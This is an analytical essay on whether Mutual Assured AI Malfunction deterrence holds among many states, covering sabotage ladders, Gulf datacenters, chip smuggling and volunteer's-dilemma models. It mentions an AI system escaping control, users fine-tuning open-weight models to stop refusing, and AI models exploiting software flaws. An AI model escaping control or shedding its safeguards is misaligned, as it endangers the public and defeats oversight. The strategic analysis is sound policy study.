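# The multipolarity objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

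## What is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and does it assume only two states?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that develop artificial intelligence. A state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The name alludes to Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

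The multipolarity objection is that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) works at best between two powers. "Multipolar" here means that more than two actors can build, host or sabotage advanced AI. Critics argue that as the number of actors grows, threats of sabotage become harder to coordinate and easier to misread, though they have mostly made the point in passing. The paper they criticize also discusses the number of actors more than MAIM's Cold War name suggests.

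### The argument for MAIM

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) begins with what happens to everyone else when one state builds ASI. According to the Center for AI Safety's own summary, AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, that state either keeps control of the system or loses it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, that if a state kept control of its superhuman AI, sole access to superhuman scientists and engineers would let it develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. They mention missile defenses, drones and cyberweapons, and they think such a state might even undo nuclear deterrence. The MAIM authors call a lead of this size a strategic monopoly, meaning that one state could dominate all others,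 including nuclear powers. Promises of good behavior would not help much. In their example, Russia would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use. If the state lost control of the AI, the system would endanger every country, so even the state's allies have reason to worry.

Both branches end with other states wanting to stop the project, and nothing in either one limits those states to a single rival.

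A state that waits may be unable to catch up because of intelligence recursion, the MAIM proposal's term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks illustrated this in a podcast interview, published as *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). In his example, a company with about 200 researchers acquires 100,000 artificial ones, each working at 100 times human speed. That is nominally the labor of ten million people, though experiments and computing power would not speed up at the same rate. A lead of a few months could then become a very large gap in capability.

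In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that such a gap would open. They estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States, and argued that it could probably steal a finished model and that a nuclear power could harden its arsenal against an AI-enabled first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a gap of months offers little reassurance once a recursion begins. The two sides disagree about how AI will progress, but MAIM requires only that governments fear the worse case enough to act on it.

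States must also be able to sabotage a rival's AI project. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that a state cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks told his interviewer that an attacker would not need a missile, because disabling the power plant next to a datacenter would be enough. Wildeford and Delaney reply that developers might hide their sites, bury them or spread training across many places, and that an owner can rebuild after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the vulnerability to last for a while because these measures take time and money that a racing state would rather spend on the race.

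The last step runs from vulnerability to restraint, and a little arithmetic shows what it requires. Take the two-state case, in which each side has one rival. Let *M* be what a state gains from a strategic monopoly, compared with halting its bid and staying level. Let *L* be what it loses, on the same comparison, if the rival disables its project, and let *s* be the chance that the rival succeeds. The bid pays when

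(1 − *s*)*M* > *sL*, that is, when *s* < *M* / (*M* + *L*).

With invented values of 100 for *M* and 25 for *L*, sabotage deters only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. If *L* is 400 instead, the threshold falls to 20 percent.

The size of *L* is disputed. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organization RAND, object that a state which halts its program loses roughly what it would lose to an attack, namely the program. *L* is then close to zero, and only near-certain sabotage would deter the state. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily to harden its sites and would face mounting pressure as its rivals escalated. They also argue that threats tied to especially risky methods, such as a recursion, could push it toward safer ones. They therefore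 think MAIM could be useful even where it fails to stop a project. This is a fair answer, but it defends MAIM as a way to slow a bid, when MAIM was originally proposed as a way to deter one.

Pressure on a rival is meant to rise in steps along an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile acts that rivals understand in the same way. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* runs from espionage through covert sabotage of training runs to open cyberattacks on datacenters or their power supply, and then to physical strikes. The paper calls an attack on any rung a maiming attack if it is meant to disable a rival's AI project. A later article, Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds the assassination of researchers and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere, an extension that is partly his own. The lower rungs also serve as warnings, since a state whose training run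 is sabotaged can learn that it has gone too far while there is still time to talk. To limit escalation further, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends placing datacenters far from cities, so that attacks on them do not harm the population.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that MAIM will arise by default. It recommends that governments stabilize it through agreed escalation ladders, transparency and verification (inspections or technical measures that let states check one another's AI projects).

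### Preemption before success, retaliation after attack

Under MAD, a state may watch its enemy build missiles for decades, and it strikes back only after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work: an unmistakable red line, an attack that the victim can see coming, a known attacker, an arsenal that survives the first strike, a counterstrike that gets through, weapons that stay under control, and a shared understanding of these conditions. They find MAIM lacking on four and doubtful on the other three.

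Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test because MAIM works by preemption. The rival disables the project before it succeeds, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear program. The threatened state can act before it is attacked, so it does not need an arsenal that could survive an attack. They argue that it also matters little whether anyone can attribute the sabotage, because it stops the project whoever carries it out. In their view, MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify, whereas MAD has lasted for generations.

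The reply removes the need for a state to be able to survive and answer a first strike, but the saboteur still risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, which China would have to consider before it attacked an American datacenter. Preemption also has a deadline that retaliation does not, since a saboteur who acts after the breakthrough has lost. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

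The change from retaliation to preemption also changes which states count as players, because a state can wreck another's AI program without having a leading one of its own. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors published the week the paper was released, predicts that Vladimir Putin, who had little chance of getting the technology first, would threaten sabotage just as Xi Jinping would. There are therefore more possible saboteurs than possible builders, and counting only the leading AI nations underestimates the number of players.

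### How many players the paper has in mind

Parts of *Superintelligence Strategy* read as if the plan involved only two states. Its comparison with MAD recalls a contest between two superpowers. Its warning against a "Manhattan Project", a crash American program to reach superintelligence first, is mainly about how China would react.

Elsewhere the authors consider more than two states. They call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy" and recommend a "multipolar regime with responsible states". They also write that a project can expect to be disabled if "any" rival finds the risk unacceptable. Under that rule, one unwilling state is enough to trigger an attack, no matter how many others would have let the project run. This could make the threat steadier or reckless, depending on who the rivals are. Hendrycks also included more than two states in his interview with Frazier and colleagues, where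 he expected most of the reduction in risk to come from dealings among "the U.S. and China and Russia" and said that losing control of an AI would endanger "lots of other states".

MAIM can cover any number of states, but it requires that destabilizing capabilities stay with rational actors. In the interview, Hendrycks used "rogue actors" as shorthand for terrorists and others who are imprudent or do not much care to survive, and he wanted to keep AI chips away from them. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post by the paper's authors, argues that powerful nations can deter each other but that nonstate actors "cannot be subject to robust deterrence". MAIM therefore depends on a separate nonproliferation policy to keep these capabilities from actors it cannot deter, and it has no fallback if that policy fails.

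The paper does not assume only two states, so the objection that MAIM does is a misreading. A better objection is that the paper asserts a multipolar version without working out how it would operate. It doesn't explain what happens when three or four governments disagree about the same project.

Some of the two-state framing comes from the critics. Wildeford and Delaney note that the paper refers to rival countries in general, but they assume the US leads and China sabotages to make the reasoning easier to follow. Delaney's later article does the same "for simplicity" and adds that the logic "applies to any pair of rival countries". He thinks Russia could take China's place, and may have more reason to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete.

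Delaney's probability estimates cover only one saboteur, China, and one target, the United States. He puts the chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70 percent. He gives about 60 percent to China then delaying the American program by at least six months, and about 60 percent to the United States then backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplying these gives roughly 25 percent. The same calculation could be done with Russia in China's place, but neither result would cover a case in which both act at once, or in which one holds off in the hope that the other will take the risk.

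Other writers also narrow the field to two states. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, quotes the original definition, which refers to "any state" and to "rivals" in the plural, but then treats the problem as one of the United States and China monitoring each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a game-theoretic study of a possible moratorium on superintelligence, does defend its two-player model. It acknowledges in a footnote that the world is multipolar, but cites the immense concentration of computing power and talent. That is a good reason to model only two builders, but a poor reason to model only two saboteurs, since sabotage requires neither the computing power nor the talent.

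### The objection and who has made it

In its strongest form, the objection is that MAIM is harder to sustain among many states than between two. Each government has to know which projects its rivals would attack and how, and to recognize an attack when it comes. Two states have one such relationship to manage, but six have fifteen, and the governments differ in what they fear and how much they have to lose. A builder that satisfies one rival may still alarm another. A state that gives up its own bid for fear of sabotage has to trust that the same fear will restrain everyone else, including states that joined no agreement. A limited attack that two experienced adversaries might both understand can also look like something worse to a third state.

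Nobody has published the objection in quite that form. The clearest version is a short 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, which contrasts the Cold War standoff with MAIM's "multiple competing actors" and concludes that more actors mean more flashpoints, misinterpretation and unintended escalation. The post doesn't explain how more actors would produce these effects. It also asserts that attacks on AI facilities would inevitably draw retaliation and spiral into large-scale war, which the number of actors alone can't establish.

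Scholars have come close to the objection without making it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that MAIM works only if the key stakeholders already believe in it, and warns that in such a regime there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". This worry grows with the number of governments that must be told, but the published argument is about belief and would also apply to two states.

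*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses preventive attack as a matter between the United States and China. One reason it gives for doubting that an attack would happen is that both countries have nuclear weapons, so neither would lightly strike the other's datacenters. It acknowledges that a visible intelligence explosion could change this, just as the Cuban missile crisis led the United States to risk nuclear war. This reason for doubt does not apply to a datacenter in a country without nuclear weapons, so the multipolar case differs in this respect from the one the paper considers.

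In their September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja do not directly address the number of states. The omission is understandable, since the critics they answer by name had raised other points. But they do call for "multilateral discussions" to clarify red lines, the thresholds meant to trigger a response when crossed. They also concede that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. They give this as a reason to put MAIM's stabilizing measures in place, but it also illustrates the concern behind the multipolarity objection, that a third state may calculate differently from the two leaders.

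## Who besides the United States and China could build, host or attack advanced AI?

The multipolarity objection rests on the claim that many actors matter in a contest over superintelligence. Whether this is true depends on what those actors would have to do. Very few countries can build the most advanced AI, more can host or pay for the datacenters, and a great many can damage a datacenter.

### Building it

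American companies lead in AI capabilities. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

China has the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as well. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be larger.

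France comes closest to being a third builder. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Paris company Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Parameter count only measures size, though, and Kimi led the open-weight models in Raschka's comparison.

A third state does not really need its own AI developer, such as France's Mistral, since it can download an open-weight model such as China's Kimi. Hardware is harder to get. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so. Even that share overstates their independence, because the figures count chips by location, and American companies own some of the chips in those countries.

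Could a third state attempt an intelligence recursion with its part of the 18 percent? Suppose a recursion takes as much computing as the leading company's present hardware can do in a year, and the third state has a tenth of that hardware. If it never buys another chip, it needs ten years. If its stock doubles every nine months, which is how fast Bogaart and colleagues find that new capacity is growing worldwide, the time *t* in years solves

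0.1 × (0.75 / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/0.75) − 1) = 1,

or about two and a half years. The size of the task and the state's share are invented, and a real recursion might need far more computing or far less. Against a leader racing at full speed, such a state has no chance. But under MAIM the leaders are supposed to be holding back, perhaps for years, and a follower that kept going would then have time to catch up.

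A third state would still need the chips to attempt a recursion. American firms lead in the most advanced chips and need export licenses to sell many of them abroad, so Washington could refuse a buyer whose plans alarmed it. China restricts its chip exports less, but its chips are weaker. For now, then, a third state could attempt a recursion only if the United States or China supplied it or failed to notice, so the two-state picture is close to right about who could build advanced AI.

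### Hosting it and paying for it

American companies want more electricity than their home grids can quickly supply. According to *If Compute is the New Oil*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia attract them with cheap energy, lighter regulation and a great deal of capital. In September 2026, *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute, described the two countries as competing for computing work that Silicon Valley was considering moving offshore.

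The largest Gulf project is a campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025 with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 is building it. One gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE, a cluster that OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, also set up a company called Humain in May 2025 to build datacenters and AI models. Gulf investors also put money directly into American developers. MGX, a state-backed investment company in Abu Dhabi, has bought a stake in OpenAI.

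Having a company's headquarters or operations, such as a datacenter, in a country is not enough to establish that its government controls them, according to *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a Cambridge study of 47 countries and territories. The study records headquarters and operations separately. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the AI supply chain positions it records, while operations in Switzerland account for one. Vietnam has more positions through local operations than through companies headquartered there.

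The Gulf governments do not fully control their clusters, because the United States controls the supply of chips. When it approved sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain in late 2025, it required both companies to meet strict security and reporting rules. G42 had already sold its holdings in Chinese technology under American pressure. Still, CSIS describes both countries as continuing to hedge, with China as a workable second supplier of AI platforms and infrastructure, and it thinks Washington is right to worry that chips sent to the Gulf could end up in China. The United States nonetheless loosened export controls on AI chips and military equipment for the UAE on July 10, 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) connects this change with the UAE's growing part in American strategy toward Iran.

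### A worked case: sabotage in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American company owns and runs a cluster in Abu Dhabi, and China sabotages it to interrupt a training run. MAIM's escalation ladder ranks attacks by severity, regardless of which country they occur in, so what follows is a reconstruction.

An attack on American-owned machines in the UAE would take place on Emirati territory and probably damage the Emirati grid as well. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have also proposed "digital embassies", in which a foreign government or company keeps its data and systems under its own country's law wherever the hardware is, so American law might govern the stolen or ruined model. The UAE would have the clearest claim to have suffered an armed attack, if the sabotage was violent enough to count as one. An American claim based on ownership would be weaker. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International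 Court of Justice held that an attack on a tanker not flying the American flag, whoever owned it, was not in itself an attack on the United States. The United States could defend the UAE if asked, or retaliate despite the weakness of its own legal claim.

China would have to guess how likely the United States was to retaliate for an attack on a cluster. Suppose that disabling the cluster is worth 100 to China and that American retaliation would do it 200 in harm. If the cluster were in Virginia and China thought retaliation 90 percent likely, the expected harm would be 180, more than the attack is worth. If the cluster were in Abu Dhabi and China put the chance at 40 percent, the expected harm would be 80 and the attack would be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but the direction seems right. A threat of sabotage is more credible when the target is in a country that has no nuclear weapons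 and whose protector may hesitate to retaliate.

However, China could also lose Emirati business and goodwill by attacking. If those are worth more than 20, the balance tips back against an attack. A saboteur without those ties would have no such losses to deduct, which is one way the identity of the rival matters as much as the number of rivals.

Disabling the datacenters that are easiest to attack may achieve little if the dangerous work is happening elsewhere. A company that expected sabotage could run its recursion in the United States, where most of the chips are, and use datacenters in Abu Dhabi to serve customers.

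An Emirati investor with a minority stake can't order an AI developer to stop a training run. It can refuse to join the next funding round, which is a real threat to a company that spends as fast as the leading AI developers do, but a weak one once the buildings are finished and the money is spent. The host government has more leverage because it can withhold electricity or permits, though Washington can respond by withholding chips. CSIS calls the relationship "asymmetric interdependence". Ownership also changes the investor's incentives. MAIM is based on the expectation that other states will fear an American breakthrough, but a state with shares in the company stands to profit from one and might prefer to protect the project. Dividends would not protect the UAE from an American strategic monopoly, but it is hard to say whether its government would see it that way.

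### The Gulf attacks of 2026

When war with Iran was looming, CSIS warned that Iran and its allies, which had already targeted pipelines and refineries in the Gulf, could attack datacenters there, the power plants that supply them and the undersea cables that connect them. Soon afterward, in March 2026, Iranian drone strikes damaged Amazon datacenters in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran later threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi.

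These events support the objection by showing that a state with no leading AI program will attack American-owned datacenters in third countries. It can do so with drones, without infiltrating a training run or owning any advanced chips. The attacks did not drive the Americans out, however. The export rules for the UAE loosened four months later, and companies were still considering Gulf sites in September.

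Iran's strikes on Amazon's datacenters and its threat against Stargate are poor evidence about MAIM. Iran was fighting a wider war, and the datacenters were valuable American property within range. Amazon's sites sell ordinary cloud computing, and there is no sign that Iran meant to stop anyone from reaching superintelligence. The threat against Stargate did single out an AI project, but it too was a way to pressure the United States and its partners during that conflict. Neither was a maiming attack in MAIM's sense. The strikes also did not test whether fear of sabotage makes a developer slow down, because Iran was not asking any developer to do so.

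### Keeping AI from non-state groups

MAIM does not try to deter terrorists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using deterrence to constrain the intent of superpowers and nonproliferation to limit the capabilities of "rogue actors", which they define to include small pariah states as well as terrorists.

Nonproliferation has three parts. Governments would track AI chips much as they track nuclear material, licensing sales and checking that the chips stay with approved owners, to keep anyone else from training a dangerous model. AI companies would tighten information security so that outsiders and disloyal employees can't steal the weights of powerful models. Developers would also build in safeguards to keep customers from getting a model's help with a bioweapon or a cyberattack.

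This is a fairly strong answer to the worry about terrorists with superintelligence, because training a frontier model takes a huge, visible installation and no terrorist group is close to having one. The answer is weaker for AI capabilities short of superintelligence.

Chip tracking has a poor record so far. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that, across 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The discrepancy is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade data alone can't prove it. Any smuggled chips went to China, which MAIM would restrain through deterrence rather than by denying it chips, but the same smugglers could supply smaller quantities to other buyers. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, one percent of $3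 billion buys 750 chips, which is too few to train a frontier model but probably enough to run several copies of an open-weight one. Hendrycks and colleagues want stricter tracking than the controls that failed here, so the case supports their proposal but also suggests that smugglers might evade it.

Safeguards also depend on the developer running the model, because a user who has downloaded the weights can train it to stop refusing requests. The leading open-weight model is Chinese, so American rules on safeguards can't prevent this without China's cooperation.

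Some groups could also attack datacenters without AI. In 2019, drones hit two Saudi oil facilities and disrupted nearly half the country's oil production. The Houthis, a Yemeni armed movement, claimed the attack. In 2024, someone cut four Red Sea cables that carried about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The Houthis were accused and denied it. Neither act required AI. Nonproliferation controls on chips and weights would not stop similar attacks on datacenters, because they only keep attackers from getting AI.

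The two categories, superpowers to be deterred and pariahs to be denied advanced AI, also leave out many countries, including France, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Decades of sanctions did not stop Iran from striking datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues could reasonably say that responsible middle powers belong in their multipolar regime, but they don't specify what its members would owe one another.

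### Open to superpowers, closed to terrorists

MAIM needs datacenters that a rival superpower can sabotage. Nonproliferation needs the same datacenters to keep terrorists out. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise security good enough to stop a well-financed terrorist group and not so good that it would stop a superpower. If *T* is the strongest attack that terrorists can mount, *S* the strongest that a superpower can mount, and *D* the strength of the defense, their advice requires

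*T* < *D* < *S*.

This was easy to aim for when skilled hackers were scarce and the best of them worked for governments. Anyone can now get some of that skill from AI models.

Suppose a leading closed model with its safeguards off could break into a well-secured company network without human help, for a few hundred dollars, when nobody was defending the network. Hacking skill would then be cheap. Terrorists might still not get into a datacenter, because a real one has staff watching for intruders, and anyone using the developer's own service would face the model's safeguards.

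But a group that can't get access to a closed model without its safeguards can wait for an open-weight model that is as good, and the wait may be short. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skill, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee gave the same model security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. This is a narrower task than breaking into a defended network, because the fixes pointed to the flaws, but it used to require specialists.

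If open models trail closed ones by six months, a datacenter has little room to set defenses that stop terrorists but not a superpower. Suppose that all hacking skill comes from AI, that terrorists use the best open model, and that the superpower uses the best public closed one. A datacenter that upgrades its defenses twice a year needs each upgrade to withstand what open models will be able to do six months later. Closed models can already do that, so the upgraded defenses also stop the superpower. If the datacenter upgrades every two months, it only has to withstand what closed models could do four months ago, and the superpower can still get in. Defenses in this range are possible, but the owner has to keep adjusting them based on estimates of what attackers can do.

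Besides public models, superpowers have spies, recruited insiders and perhaps unreleased AI, and they can bomb a datacenter's power plant. *S* is therefore well above anything in the simplified case, and it is possible to follow the advice. But most of that extra margin comes from means other than ordinary hacking. As datacenters improve their cyber defenses to keep up with terrorists, covert cyber sabotage is likely to be among the first options a superpower loses, and missiles among the last. Good security against non-state groups could therefore remove some of the quiet, limited steps that MAIM's ladder was supposed to give rivals before open violence.

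### Building resilience instead

Two RAND researchers would drop the requirement to stay vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental work.) They draw on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They aim to avoid disaster along the way, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it. They attribute much of the danger to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives an all-out race.

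*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by Michael Mazarr for another RAND project, makes a similar argument. Mazarr calls MAIM compelling but objects to a world in which great powers threaten to attack one another to control AI. He proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

Resilience is attractive when there are many possible attackers. A cluster with spare power, backups in several places and good air defense is better protected against Iran, the Houthis and criminal gangs, and its owner does not have to predict which of them will attack or what would deter each one. Under MAIM, by contrast, the owner has to decide which attackers should be able to succeed.

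Resilience also weakens the threat on which MAIM relies. A datacenter hardened against Iranian drones is harder for China to disable too. If Frelinger and Mueller are right that exaggerated hopes of a lasting lead drive an all-out race, a weaker threat may be acceptable, because a rival that expects to catch up has less reason to attack. But if *Superintelligence Strategy* is right that the leader could gain a strategic monopoly, the rival would still want to stop the project and would have fewer ways to do it short of war.

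## Do more potential saboteurs make the threat stronger or weaker?

Under the MAIM paper's "any rival" rule, one unwilling state is enough to trigger sabotage, so by a simple count each new rival strengthens the threat.

### When one saboteur is enough

Delaney's estimate of about 25 percent for the two-state case is a starting point for considering more saboteurs. Delaney multiplies a 0.7 chance that China expects disempowerment (the end of Communist Party rule or of China's standing as a great power), a 0.6 chance that it then attacks effectively, and a 0.6 chance that the United States then backs down. Delaney finds the strategic logic of attacking strong, but thinks a government might struggle psychologically and institutionally to start an attack.

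Now add a second state that shares China's fear and has its own, independent 60 percent chance of acting. Both hold off with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, so at least one attacks with a probability of 84 percent. The estimate becomes

0.7 × 0.84 × 0.6 ≈ 0.35.

This extension is illustrative and not Delaney's own. A third saboteur would raise the figure to about 39 percent, and no number of saboteurs could raise it above 42 percent, because the rivals must still feel threatened and the United States must still back down. Even the first increase depends on Moscow deciding independently, since its presence would not raise the figure if it simply copied Beijing's decision.

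Russia is the obvious candidate for the second saboteur, but it differs from China in ways that could strengthen or weaken the threat. Delaney notes that China might hold off because it expects to catch up quickly, by theft if necessary. Russia has less hope of catching up and so more reason to attack. But he also expects the United States to back down more readily if China offers to slow its own program in return, and Russia doesn't have much of a program to slow. The United States might also be more stubborn if two countries were attacking it. The second saboteur would add nothing overall only if the chance of the United States backing down fell from 60 percent to about 43 percent.

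### Waiting for another state to act

The calculation also assumes that each state remains 60 percent likely to act, no matter how many others could act instead. That is doubtful, because every threatened state benefits from sabotage even if another state carries it out. The state that does so invites retaliation and uses up spies and hacking methods that it may have spent years putting in place. Each state therefore has a reason to wait for another to act.

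Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann (1985) analyzed in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Suppose each of *n* rivals gains *b* if the project stops, and any state that attacks loses *c*, which is less than *b*. One attack is enough to stop the project, and the rivals decide at the same time without consulting each other. A state that attacks is certain to get *b* − *c*, while a state that waits gets *b* if at least one other state attacks and nothing otherwise.

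If every state waits with the same probability *q*, then in equilibrium a state must do equally well by acting and by waiting. Otherwise it would always choose the better option. So

*b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)) = *b* − *c*, which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).

The chance that all *n* states wait is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If the cost of sabotage is half the benefit, a single rival always acts, because nobody else will. With two rivals, each waits half the time, and there is a 25 percent chance that nobody acts. With five, each waits 84 percent of the time, and the chance that nobody acts rises to 42 percent. In this model, more potential saboteurs make the threat weaker.

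The two calculations differ in how much less likely each state becomes to act when others could also act. In Delaney's case, a second potential saboteur would weaken the threat only if its presence cut each state's chance of acting from 60 percent to below about 37 percent.

Experiments suggest that people hold back less than the theory predicts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, put the choice to students in Mannheim, with some groups again facing a cost of half the benefit. In pairs, 39 percent waited, and in groups of five, 72 percent did. If the players choose independently, nobody acts in 15 percent of pairs and 19 percent of groups of five, a much smaller rise than the predicted one from 25 to 42 percent. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that cases in which nobody volunteered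 became rarer in larger groups. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments usually show individuals holding back more in larger groups, but typically don't show those groups failing more often. Students playing for a few marks are a poor guide to governments risking war, but the results are a reason not to treat the 42 percent as a forecast.

The theory's prediction changes with its assumptions. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) showed that a larger group may be more likely to act if its members are uncertain enough about one another's costs and benefits. Governments are uncertain about one another's costs, and a larger group of them is more likely to include one that has little to lose from sabotage.

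The cost to each state may also fall when several act. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (Amir, Machowska and Tian) models this case, using naval patrols against pirates as one example. Suppose the cost of acting alone is half the benefit, and each additional saboteur halves the cost to everyone who acts. Under the paper's formula, the chance that nobody acts is then 11 percent with two potential saboteurs and 20 percent with five. If the cost of acting alone is low enough, someone is more likely to act in a larger group than in a small one. It is unclear whether sabotage resembles patrolling in this way. Retaliation spread over several attackers might hurt each one less, but two uncoordinated intrusions into the same network could easily expose each other.

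### Who is expected to go first

If one state has far more to lose than the others, or can attack far more easily, it may act because it knows that the others expect it to and won't act themselves.

Diekmann also tested this. In pairs where acting cost one player 20 and the other 80, for a benefit of 100, 84 percent of the low-cost players acted and 7 percent of the high-cost players did. When the costs were 40 and 50, low-cost players in pairs were still more likely to act, with 67 percent acting compared with 45 percent of the others. In groups of five with one low-cost member and the same two costs, the pattern reversed, and 30 percent of the low-cost players acted compared with 56 percent of the others.

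The students could see everyone's costs and benefits, but governments would have to guess at each other's. That is hard for Russia and China, the most likely saboteurs under MAIM. Russia may have the most to lose from an American breakthrough, while China probably has the stronger means of covert sabotage, so each could reasonably expect the other to volunteer.

The order of decisions also matters. *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes* (Konrad, 2024) models threatened players who can each neutralize potential raiders before a raid. In the model, raids are fewest when the players decide in order from the least attractive target to the most attractive. Governments watching a rival's AI project have no agreed order, so the favorable one isn't guaranteed under MAIM.

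### Attacks that come too early

The risk discussed so far is that no government attacks a project that threatens everyone. The "any rival" rule also allows a single government to attack a harmless project.

Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse" in AI development, in which the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone when developers disagree about what is safe. Sabotage has the opposite effect, because the most fearful government sets the limit on AI development for everyone, even if other governments see less danger.

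Suppose that in any year each state has a 5 percent chance of mistaking an ordinary training run for a bid for dominance and attacking it. With five states, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent. One state would take five years to reach the same risk. The 5 percent rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If all five governments relied on the same misleading intelligence, the chance would be closer to 5 percent. *Against racing to AGI* gives an example of such an error, in which a state wrongly believes that its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular datacenter, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its work, and considers firing missiles at the building.

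Waiting can prevent these errors only when the mistaken state expects others to act. A state that thinks it alone has noticed the danger is in the position of the single rival in Diekmann's game, who always acts. An obvious bid for dominance encourages waiting because every rival can see it. In the model, a larger group can therefore be both slower to stop a real bid and quicker to attack a harmless project.

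Hendrycks and Khoja's general reply to worries about premature attack is that the danger comes from the race for superintelligence, which would frighten rivals even if no one had proposed MAIM. They accept that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken escalation, but they think MAIM's stabilizing measures reduce that risk.

The reply succeeds against critics who compare MAIM with a calm world, because five nervous governments would be watching one another's datacenters even without MAIM. Even *Against racing to AGI*, which is critical of MAIM, leaves open whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

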